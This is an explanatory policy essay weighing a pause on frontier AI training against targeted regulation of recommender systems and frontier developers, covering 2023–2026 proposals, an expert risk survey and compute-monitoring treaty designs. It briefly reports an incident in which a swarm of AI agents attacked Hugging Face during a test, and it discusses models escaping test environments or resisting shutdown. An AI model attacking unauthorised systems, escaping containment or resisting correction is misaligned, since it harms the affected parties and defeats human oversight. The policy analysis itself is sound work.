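# A pause on frontier AI or targeted regulation: how advocates set priorities

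## What the two demands are and who makes them

People who want to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence causes or might cause ask governments for two kinds of measures. Some ask for a pause, which would halt the training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, until stated conditions are met. Others ask for targeted regulation, which sets rules for a particular system, use or duty but still lets companies train new frontier models. One target is the recommender system, the software that selects and orders what each person sees in a social media feed. Another is the conduct of the companies that build frontier models. Many people support measures of both kinds and disagree only about which should come first.

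### Frontier models and recommender systems

A frontier model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a neural network, which turns an input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer has the network predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text and other data, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, so few companies can afford it. The developer then trains the model on examples of good answers, and after that by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task such as writing a program, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

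Deployment means putting the model to use. The public sees external deployment, through a chat window or a paid connection for other firms' software. A company can also deploy a model internally, well before any release, to write code and run experiments for its successor. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and a rule that takes effect only when a product goes on sale does not cover it. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, acknowledged that the industry's older safety frameworks dealt mainly with the deployment of finished models and less with what happens during development.

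A recommender system does a narrower job. When someone opens a video app, the system gathers candidate videos, estimates how likely the user is to click on each one, comment on it or watch to the end, and ranks the videos by a score that combines these estimates. It records what the user does next, and the company uses the record to train it further. Most critics of recommender systems object to engagement optimisation, which means training a system to maximise measurable behaviour of this kind. The models involved are usually far smaller than a frontier model, and companies update them all the time, so there is no single giant training run for a regulator to stop. A halt to frontier training also wouldn't change the feeds that people scroll through today.

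### From a ban to a slower pace

The first demand has several versions, the strictest of which is a ban on superintelligence. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints the definition that accompanied a 2025 public statement, which describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in the US Congress that would make such a ban permanent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), they define superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

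A ban of this kind is strict in its duration and its penalties, but it may forbid less in the near term than a pause would. A company could lawfully train next year's model as long as that model fell short of the line. (Whether anyone can tell beforehand where a training run will end up is another matter.)

An indefinite pause has no such gap. It would forbid training any model above a set level of capability or computing power, including models that nobody regards as superintelligent, and would end only once its conditions were met. Sanders and Casar included such a pause in the same bill. It would stop development of the most advanced systems until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had established safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy those systems. The department does not exist yet, so the halt could be short or very long.

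A time-limited pause forbids the same training runs, but only for a set period. The template is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The letter called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that this did not mean a ban on AI research in general or on the use of systems already on the market.

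A conditional pause starts only when a model shows a specified dangerous capability or lacks specified safeguards. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, supported this kind of pause in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. He wanted the law to make an individual lab stop frontier training if it could not pass required safety tests, until it could. But he opposed forcing every lab to slow down for its own sake, at least on the evidence he had until July 2026.

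Pacing is the mildest version of a pause. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for domestic rules from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, defines it as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. In practice, developers could have to wait between two models or complete compulsory safety work before the next training run, so training would continue, but later than it otherwise would. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, offers a small example. It moved the pretraining of its next advanced model from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. The aim was to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, which is how far the model pursues the aims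 its developers intend. Anthropic chose this delay for itself, whereas the 2023 signatories wanted every lab to pause at once for at least six months.

### Two kinds of targeted regulation

Rules for recommender systems regulate a use of AI. A legislature could require platforms to offer a chronological feed, forbid engagement optimisation on children's accounts, or make companies publish an assessment of how their ranking affects users. Child-safety groups, consumer organisations and researchers who study the platforms usually advocate these rules. They are worried about products that billions of people already use, and people can agree with them without holding any view on superintelligence.

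Rules for frontier developers regulate a company's conduct. One common proposal is the audit, in which somebody outside the company checks its safety tests and the conclusions it draws from them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for example, proposes that developers publish a summary of their test results, a framework explaining how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and a system card (a document on a particular model's capabilities and risks). California and New York law already require this much, according to Anthropic. Anthropic would add regular reports on a developer's overall risk and a published review by at least one qualified independent evaluator.

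Incident reporting is a simpler duty. A developer must tell the authorities when, for example, its model breaks out of a test environment or attacks a computer system that nobody told it to attack. Liability rules make a developer pay for harm that its model has caused. Much of their effect depends on whether a company can escape liability by showing that it followed the safety rules. InfoCom reported that companies could not do so under the proposal that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in November 2026.

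Legislators in several US states have taken up this second kind of regulation, and some of the regulated companies want it too. Anthropic backed transparency bills in California (SB 53), New York (RAISE) and Illinois (SB 315), according to The Decoder's account of an earlier Amodei essay. In that essay, Amodei called such laws insufficient and asked for mandatory third-party testing for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He also wanted a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw a model that poses unacceptable risk. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a detailed proposal, and that the proposals were remarkably similar.

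The two demands begin to overlap when regulators have the power to block a model. A rule that only lets an agency keep a model off the market counts as targeted regulation, because the developer may still train the model. A rule that lets the agency stop a training run when safeguards fall short is a conditional pause, even if its sponsors call it something else.

### How the demands developed, 2023 to 2026

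One letter in 2023 included both demands. Besides the six-month halt, its signatories called for liability rules for harm caused by AI, more public money for safety research, and new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI, as Fortune (2023) reported. The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures on the institute's website, but no lab adopted the pause.

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 had a narrower target, calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, puts the number of signatories at over 50,000. The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the step. In 2023 the institute had used GPT-4 as the threshold and six months as the minimum length of a pause. The 2025 statement sets no such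 threshold or minimum, and it does not say who would decide whether a consensus exists.

The next initiative, a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", was published on 28 July 2026. It had signatures from 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies when thezvi reprinted it the next day. The signatories warned that automated AI research could make AI systems too capable for anyone to understand or control, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over its own development. They did not ask anyone to pause or slow down immediately. The Decoder also interpreted the statement as a request for a workable way to slow AI development.

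That restraint helps explain who signed. One count in thezvi's post puts the signatories at 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind lab, roughly 10, 3 and 2 per cent of staff as estimated from LinkedIn. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, as did several other research heads, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The signatories want different things from the tools they asked for. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, while a colleague who signed said he opposed stopping. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction, thought the statement was decent by the standards of 2024 but still far too soft.

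Pressure for something more immediate grew after an incident that same month, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. On 3 September, five state legislators behind the frontier safety laws of New York, Illinois and California called on the labs to set up a pacing framework at once, which the labs would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. The legislators said they did not see this as a replacement for government action, but they expected AI to move faster than legislation (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

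In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published later that month, Amodei (2026) said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI development, and because a more capable swarm with the same disposition as the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and Altman also distinguished pacing from stopping. Of the September proposals described here, only the Sanders–Casar bill includes a pause,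 and the Los Angeles Times thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

The companies' position has moved again since then. On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", yet one of his five principles amounts to a conditional pause. As InfoCom describes it, the principle would allow the authorities to prevent the training or deployment of a model whose capabilities pass set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Another principle would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily.

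OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also from late November, makes a similar proposal. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, which OpenAI would define partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The company also said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, even though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage and it didn't know whether its rivals worked to comparable standards.

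Advocates of a ban were unimpressed. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Casar repeating his call to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. In the same report, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked much of the essay but complained that the one federal bill Anthropic had supported would override certain state AI laws and restrict the government's power to block dangerous models. Anthropic's support for that bill is hard to reconcile with its support for state bills, which is a reason to treat a chief executive's essay and his company's lobbying as separate evidence of what the company wants.

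At the end of 2026, an advocate can choose among a bill containing a ban and a pause, pacing proposals that the largest developers say they favour, duties on those developers that some states have already enacted, and rules for recommender systems, which were not the aim of any of these letters and essays. Endorsing all four takes almost no effort, but a group campaigning with five staff, one year's funding and a single meeting with the chair of a legislative committee has to decide what to ask for first.

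## Which harms each measure can reach

A pause and targeted regulation act on different causes of harm, so a group that can campaign for only one at first has to start from the harm it wants to prevent. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note that the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists threats ranging from algorithmic bias to a catastrophic loss of control over AI. They add that privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud already harm people every day. Those harms would continue even if nobody trained another model, which suggests checking whether a halt to training would prevent the harm a group cares about.

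### The continuation test

A training pause stops companies from training new frontier models but leaves existing models in use. For as long as it lasts, it prevents harms that depend on a model nobody has built yet, but it doesn't remove harms that would continue without new models.

A pause can often address only part of a harm. If the harm already exists and would grow with better models, a pause can slow the growth but can't undo the existing harm. Some growth would continue even during a pause, because businesses take years to find uses for a model, programmers connect it to better tools, and criminals learn how to exploit it. Some developers also publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run a copy. Neither a pause nor a later law can recall every copy.

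A rule on one use of AI can prevent a harm that passes through a product regulators can identify, such as a video feed. A rule on one developer can prevent a harm that depends on a model that few companies can build and that they still control. Neither rule helps much when thousands of employers or fraudsters cause the harm with tools that anyone can get, and the remedy then lies in labour law, policing or some other field.

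Both questions are about reach, meaning whether a measure acts on a cause of the harm. A measure won't prevent a harm it doesn't reach, however well governments enforce it. A measure that does reach the harm can still fail, for instance because companies evade it.

### Eight harms compared

The table applies both questions to eight harms. "Growth only" means the measure could limit the extra harm from new models but would not reduce today's level. The entries are judgements about causes, and some are open to dispute.

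| Harm | Pause on frontier training | Recommender rules | Frontier-developer rules | Reached by none of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Yes, for models not yet built | No | Partly, through testing, containment and powers to block a model | Failures of open-weight copies already in circulation |
| AI-assisted biological attack | Growth only | No | Partly, through refusals, user checks and protection of weights | Access to materials and laboratories |
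| Cyberattack | Growth only | No | Partly, for models that developers still control | Attackers running their own copies; unrepaired software |
| Fraud and deepfakes | Very little | Partly, where ranked posts spread the fraud | Partly, for frontier companies' own products | Small, widely available voice and image generators |
| Job loss | Growth only | No | Very little | Employers' decisions; support for workers |
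| Concentration of power | Uncertain | Partly, for platforms' influence over what people see | Very little | Ownership, market structure and taxation |
| Addictive feeds harming children | No | Yes | No | Features other than ranking, such as notifications |
| Amplification of hatred and propaganda | Very little | Yes, for amplification by ranking | Partly, for material made with frontier models | Private messages and deliberate sharing |

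The case for a pause is strongest for loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and people can no longer stop or correct it. Existing agents can already cause small incidents of this kind, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, and could still do so during a pause. The catastrophic version requires a system capable enough to resist every attempt to shut it down, and a pause keeps developers from training one. One expert consulted by Saeri and colleagues argued that dangerous capabilities are hard to predict and control because they emerge as developers scale up their systems. If that is right, a rule that relies on testing the finished model takes effect only after such capabilities may already have emerged.

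By contrast, a pause wouldn't reach addictive feeds, because the ranking systems behind them don't depend on frontier training. A recommender rule would act on the cause directly, but it wouldn't cover companion chatbots. Protecting children who become attached to those would take a rule for chatbots.

### Cyberattack and biological attack

Cyberattacks would also continue during a pause, because attackers can use existing models to look for flaws in software and write malicious code. A pause would still prevent some attacks, since more capable models would do this faster and with less human help. How many it prevents depends on whether attackers or defenders make better use of the time. Defenders could use today's models to find and repair the flaws those models help attackers exploit, and if they worked fast enough, the danger might even fall. But attackers would be practising too, and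 organisations that leave old software unrepaired would gain nothing from the delay.

Rules for frontier developers can cover models already in use. A government could require a company to offer advanced cyber functions only to vetted customers, monitor for misuse and protect its weights from theft. These measures would not stop someone running an open-weight model on a private machine. But because they can apply to current models, an advocate worried about attacks on hospitals next winter has more reason to ask for them than one worried about the models of 2029, who has more reason to ask for a pause.

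Biological attack is a similar case, but the evidence concerns what models can do, not how often people attack. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, scored the feasibility of laboratory protocols that successive models could write. Protocols for bacteriology and virology passed the institute's threshold of five during 2025, and those for bacteriology came close to nine on the ten-point scale by 2026. On that measure, most of the possible rise has already happened, and a pause would not reverse it. Besides a good protocol, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Future models might help with these too, for example by working out why an experiment failed, and a pause could prevent that.

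Developer rules can reach misuse that passes through a company's own service. They can require models to refuse dangerous requests and outside testers to check how easily a determined user can get around those refusals. Controls on who can order dangerous genetic material are not part of any of the three measures, but they would work whichever model an attacker used, and even if the attacker used none.

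### Fraud and propaganda

A fraudster can clone a voice to demand money from somebody's parents without a frontier model, because small programs can imitate voices and faces, and many run on an ordinary computer. A pause would therefore do very little about this fraud, and rules that apply only to the largest developers would miss most of the tools. Rules on recommender systems help when a platform's ranking pushes a fake celebrity's investment advice to thousands of people, but not when the fraudster telephones the victim. Banks that delay suspicious transfers and police who pursue the gangs address more of the problem.

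Propaganda has two stages, and different measures reach them. Somebody has to produce the material, and frontier models make that cheaper. Then somebody has to see it, and on large platforms the recommender system has much to do with who does. Developer rules can limit production with the companies' own models, for instance by requiring them to detect and close the accounts of influence operations. Recommender rules act on the second stage, and they apply whether a person or a machine wrote the post. This matters for hatred in particular, since people wrote plenty of it before language models existed. (Some advocates go further and claim that bad recommender systems also raise existential risk.)

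### Job loss and concentration of power

Job losses would continue for a while under a pause, because employers have not yet put existing models to every use they could. A long pause might still prevent larger losses by delaying systems able to do whole jobs, and it would give workers and governments time to adapt. Narrower safety rules would do little to prevent job losses, because a company can replace its translators with a safe, well-tested model without breaking them.

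One expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues complained that a question about harm alone ignores the gains on the other side. In the expert's example, which the trade news site PPC Land quotes, 200 graphic designers on $50,000 a year each lose a year's work, and the damage exceeds $1 million even if everybody else benefits. (It comes to $10 million.) For an advocate, the example also shows that some of this harm is already happening and that reducing it requires labour or social policy.

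A pause could increase or reduce the concentration of power. It would stop the leading developers from drawing further ahead in capability and might let others catch up to the permitted level. But the leaders would keep their customers, chips and cash, and nobody could overtake them by training a better model. Developer rules could also favour large companies, which can afford auditors more easily than small ones. Saeri and colleagues argue that model-level safeguards can't resolve such structural problems, which call for competition policy, labour protections and other governance arrangements.

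National borders limit all of these measures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that the world might still be at risk if one country regulates AI with dangerous capabilities and others do not. This applies equally to a pause and to an audit rule. Recommender rules depend less on foreign cooperation, because a country that changes its own children's feeds protects those children whatever other countries do.

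### Halting training and halting sale

Campaigners sometimes say "stop AI" when they mean one of several things. A halt on training prevents new frontier models from being created, while a halt on deployment and sale takes existing models away from users or keeps new ones from reaching them. The 2023 open letter asked only for a halt on training.

Withdrawing existing frontier models from sale would reach far more present harm than a training pause. Fraudsters and intruders would lose the commercial services they now use, and employers would have to stop replacing staff with them. The damage would be correspondingly large, because hospitals, programmers and network defenders would lose the same services. The open-weight copies and the feeds would remain, since neither depends on anyone selling access to a frontier model.

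A milder version forbids only new releases, as the approval requirement in the Sanders–Casar bill partly does. Existing products stay on the market under such a rule, so their harms remain.

A ban on sale doesn't address loss of control, because it doesn't cover internal deployment, and a dangerous system could escape from inside the company even if it had no customers. Only a halt that includes training, or strict rules on internal use, would address that risk. An advocate who wants to reduce both present fraud and future loss of control would need to call for a halt to both training and sale, a much larger demand than any in the 2026 statements.

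### What 272 experts expected

How much each of these harms matters is a separate question. Saeri and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland tried to compare them by asking 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 categories of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The survey's three rounds ran from September to November 2025, before the incidents of 2026, and 214 people completed all three.

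Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other participants volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. About 45 per cent of those who gave an employer worked at universities and 4 per cent at frontier AI companies. Experts estimated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

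MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, has published the wording of the question. Experts divided 100 points among negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic harm to show how likely each was "over the next 5 years (2025-2030)". They had to assume business as usual, which meant no additional measures specific to AI. The period ended in September 2030, so the common summary that catastrophe could come "before 2030" is slightly off.

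Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or damage on a similar scale to something less tangible, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. This makes some press coverage misleading. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm that "could kill millions", but an expert could have given the same answer while expecting enormous financial losses and no deaths.

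On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 categories at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm. The five with the highest severity scores were these:

| Risk category | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
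| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 7% |

The 7 per cent for false information comes from PPC Land and the other figures from Saeri and colleagues. The 18 categories also include misalignment, at roughly 17 per cent, and governance failure. "Pragmatic mitigations" meant that governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under that assumption, five categories stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

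The order of the top five deserves little weight, because their severity scores differ by 0.05 on a five-point scale and the intervals around the probabilities overlap. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the score is an average over all five levels. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm (level 3) therefore scores 3.0, the same as a risk with a 50 per cent chance of negligible harm (level 1) and a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe (level 5). The probability of catastrophe is more useful to an advocate who cares most about the worst outcomes, though it doesn't distinguish a million deaths from human extinction.

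The 18 probabilities also cannot be added together. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), an MIT press release, says that the categories overlap and the risks are not independent. For instance, an AI-assisted biological attack could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

The estimates may also be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and each rated the risks closest to their own work. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. Earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, though these figures are lower partly because the tournaments used a stricter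 definition of catastrophe, which could require 800 million deaths. The experts' answers are a useful record of what informed and probably worried people believed in late 2025, but they are not measured frequencies.

The survey offers limited help in choosing between a pause and narrower rules. The experts expected ordinary precautions to cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by nearly half, which might encourage supporters of developer rules. But Saeri and colleagues described those precautions in a single sentence, so each expert may have imagined a different set, and some may have included measures that others would call a pause. The researchers also did not ask which measures would work. They mention a moratorium on frontier development as one possible response to a catastrophic risk that other measures can't effectively reduce, but they don't say that any of the 24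 risks fits that description.

The list's 24 categories also omit addictive feeds. The closest categories are exposure to toxic content, emotional dependence on AI systems, and "loss of consensus reality", which covers personalised, AI-generated misinformation that creates filter bubbles. When all the experts could name their three greatest concerns, 21.6 per cent chose loss of consensus reality, the same share as for dangerous capabilities. Because the experts weren't asked about addictive feeds, advocates of a pause can't cite the ranking as evidence that they consider children's feeds a minor problem.

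## What a pause would do and how it could fail

Advocates expect a pause to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but passing a law isn't enough. The law has to cover the training runs that matter, inspectors have to catch violations, and rival countries have to stop as well. Researchers and governments must then use the time to make the next models safer. If any of these steps fails, the risk could remain unchanged, and some critics think a pause would increase it.

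Two proposals set out the steps. The campaign group PauseAI published a short one, which it has revised several times. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a much longer one, with a full draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and think the only acceptable course is to prevent superintelligence until researchers know how to align it.

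### A limit on training

Both proposals limit the amount of computation used to train a model. A legislature can't simply forbid dangerous models, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists, but a developer can estimate the computation before training starts. Computation is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on two numbers. The total for a training run is the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each chip completes per second and by the number of seconds they run.

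PauseAI (2024) would forbid training any general AI system that has more than 10¹² parameters (weights), uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities, unless its developer can guarantee that it is safe. A later version, PauseAI (2025), replaced the GPT-4 comparison with a score of 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

The MIRI draft sets the limit ten times lower than PauseAI does. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and they count both as near the frontier of their time. Both models exceed MIRI's limit but fall below PauseAI's, so PauseAI's proposal could have covered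 them only through its condition on capability. PauseAI concedes that it is hard to predict before training whether a model will meet that condition.

A pause reduces risk only if its limit on training computation stays below the point where models become dangerous. Nobody knows where that point is, so Scher and colleagues chose a low limit. Keeping the limit below that point is harder, because better algorithms get more capability from the same computation. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a lawful training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would, after ten years, produce what takes about 10²⁷ FLOP today. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research that leads towards superintelligence and let the treaty's members change the thresholds. PauseAI suggests limiting the publication of new training methods. Under either proposal, governments would restrict what scientists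 may study or publish, and algorithms are far easier to hide than data centres.

### Monitoring chips and data centres

Few companies can make the specialised chips that frontier training needs. Under the MIRI draft, member states would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip), or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would need physical access to the monitored chips at first, though tamper-resistant devices on them might later do some of the checking.

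An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and a developer might get half of that in practice. Sixteen H100s, the limit, would then perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ a second, reaching the lower threshold of 10²² in about two weeks and 10²⁴ in about four years. A small group with a legal, unmonitored set of chips could therefore do a training run that needs approval, but probably not a prohibited one, unless it linked many such sets over the internet. PauseAI lists methods for this kind of decentralised training among the research that governments might have to restrict.

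The monitoring works only if inspectors find nearly all the large clusters, including those bought before the agreement, and only while chips remain hard to make. PauseAI expects people will eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. Counting chips in data centres would then be useless, so PauseAI would also consider limiting improvements in chips.

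### Agreement between states

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about everyone else, the next competitor might need a couple of years. Both estimates are for reaching today's frontier, and nobody knows how far beyond it superintelligence lies.

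PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would be safer if they all stopped. It proposes a treaty with penalties. Economic sanctions might be enough, but PauseAI doesn't rule out military intervention in extreme cases. A government that wrongly suspected a secret project could therefore start a war. The MIRI draft also provides for sanctions and for disrupting forbidden projects, but it tries to make mistakes rarer by letting the United States and China each check compliance by their own means. The two countries would form the council that governs the agreement, and other states could join it later.

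Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet. MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research suggests a more modest start, which it calls an off switch. Governments would build the capacity to monitor frontier development and halt it, without having to agree that a halt is necessary. A disaster that governments recognise as a warning could later persuade them to use it. The off switch might appeal to officials who worry more about terrorism than extinction, and it would shorten the delay between deciding on a pause and having one.

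### Time and its uses

Both proposals would last until developers can build advanced AI safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty, gives an example of the alternative they fear, a plan in which US companies race ahead of China and then have perhaps a couple of months to solve every remaining safety problem.

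But delay lowers the risk only if people use it well. Researchers could study why existing models misbehave and develop ways to tell from a model's weights what it will do. Governments could train inspectors and write testing standards, and companies could protect their weights from theft. If most of the money instead goes into making current models more profitable, a ten-year pause could end with better chips and researchers who still can't explain or predict how models behave. Neither proposal specifies how much of the computing power freed from frontier training should go to safety research, which I think is a gap. PauseAI would at least let its international agency approve some larger training runs, if the developer can assure their safety, so that researchers could learn from bigger systems.

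It is also possible that nobody ever finds a way to align superintelligence. PauseAI's position is that developers should then never build it.

### Elmore's case for an indefinite pause

In 2023, Holly Elmore, an American campaigner who came to AI from animal advocacy, argued for an indefinite global pause. Her argument starts with the burden of proof, since companies can now continue until someone else shows that their products are too dangerous. Under a pause, they would have to show that the next model is safe before building it. They would have to wait as long as its safety was unknown, and the rule would still make sense if alignment turned out to be impossible.

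Elmore thinks a pause is feasible because few companies can afford frontier training and one chipmaker, Nvidia, has a near-monopoly. Starting early would help keep the industry that concentrated. Some people would rather wait and stop just short of superintelligence, when researchers could study the most informative models. Elmore replies that nobody knows where the last safe point is, and that a breach of the pause would do far more damage if the next step were superintelligence. Campaigners also can't time a pause to the year, because they can't predict how long it will take to win one.

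The other half of Elmore's argument concerns method. When she wrote, most people who worried about AI risk did technical research, took jobs at AI companies or advised officials privately. Elmore calls this the inside game and thinks it leaves them dependent on the companies' goodwill. An outside evaluator who criticises a company too sharply may lose access to its models. If the public were angry enough, the company would need the evaluator's approval more than the evaluator needed access. Radical demands can also make moderate ones look reasonable. In animal advocacy, some groups negotiate with meat producers while others protest outside, and the protests give the producers a reason to negotiate.

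As precedents, Elmore cites the movements against slavery, for women's suffrage and against drink-driving. She doesn't claim that advocacy usually works, only that a small chance is worth a lot when the stakes are this high and so few people are trying. It also costs little and can recruit people who would never become researchers. (She includes the American temperance movement, which did win its ban on alcohol. The country repealed it after 13 years.)

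Elmore favors asking for a pause, even though "regulate AI" sounds easier to win. She argues that people can interpret a call for regulation in many conflicting ways, while "pause" is short and hard to twist into something harmful. She also expects the demand to help if it fails, by making licensing or compulsory monitoring look like a compromise. Even bureaucratic delay would be welcome to someone who expects catastrophe within five years. US federal agencies, for example, take 3.4 years on average to complete an environmental assessment.

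I find the argument about the burden of proof stronger than the one about the message. A slogan doesn't determine what kind of pause legislators will write, and PauseAI itself warns that a national pause, or a poorly enforced international one, might be worse than none. Elmore claims that a pause would address all harms from AI, but she qualifies this by saying it would keep existing harms from getting worse, and a pause wouldn't do even that for addictive feeds.

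### Belrose's argument that a pause would backfire

Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, argued in the same debate that a pause would make catastrophe more likely. Engineers make most things safe by trying them and fixing the faults they find. In her view, a pause would confine alignment researchers to older models, whose faults they already know how to handle fairly well. She points to the years before 2020, when the field had no general-purpose model to experiment on and produced mostly theory, much of which she considers mistaken. The comparison is only partly fair, because researchers would still have today's capable models to study during a pause.

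She also expects a pause to push development to less careful places. Companies in countries that had paused could secretly rent chips abroad, and the researchers who cared least about safety would be the first to move. Lawful developers would look for gaps in the definition of a frontier model. Governments that had paused would see the others catch up, then either rush to lift the restrictions or threaten war.

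Belrose also objects to an enforceable global treaty. She thinks governments are very unlikely to agree to one, but that if they did, the power needed to enforce it might turn into a permanent global tyranny. Scher and colleagues admit that their own agreement creates some opportunities for authoritarian rule, though they think it creates fewer than the present course does. Other critics of Belrose replied that states have controlled nuclear material for decades without a world government, and that large data centres are no harder to control. They also accused her of attacking a straw man, since advocates wanted a treaty with conditions for ending it, not a brief halt in a few countries. Belrose had anticipated this objection, and thinks advocates should be judged by the pause that governments are likely to adopt. I think she is right about that, because campaigners can't ensure that governments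 adopt the pause they want.

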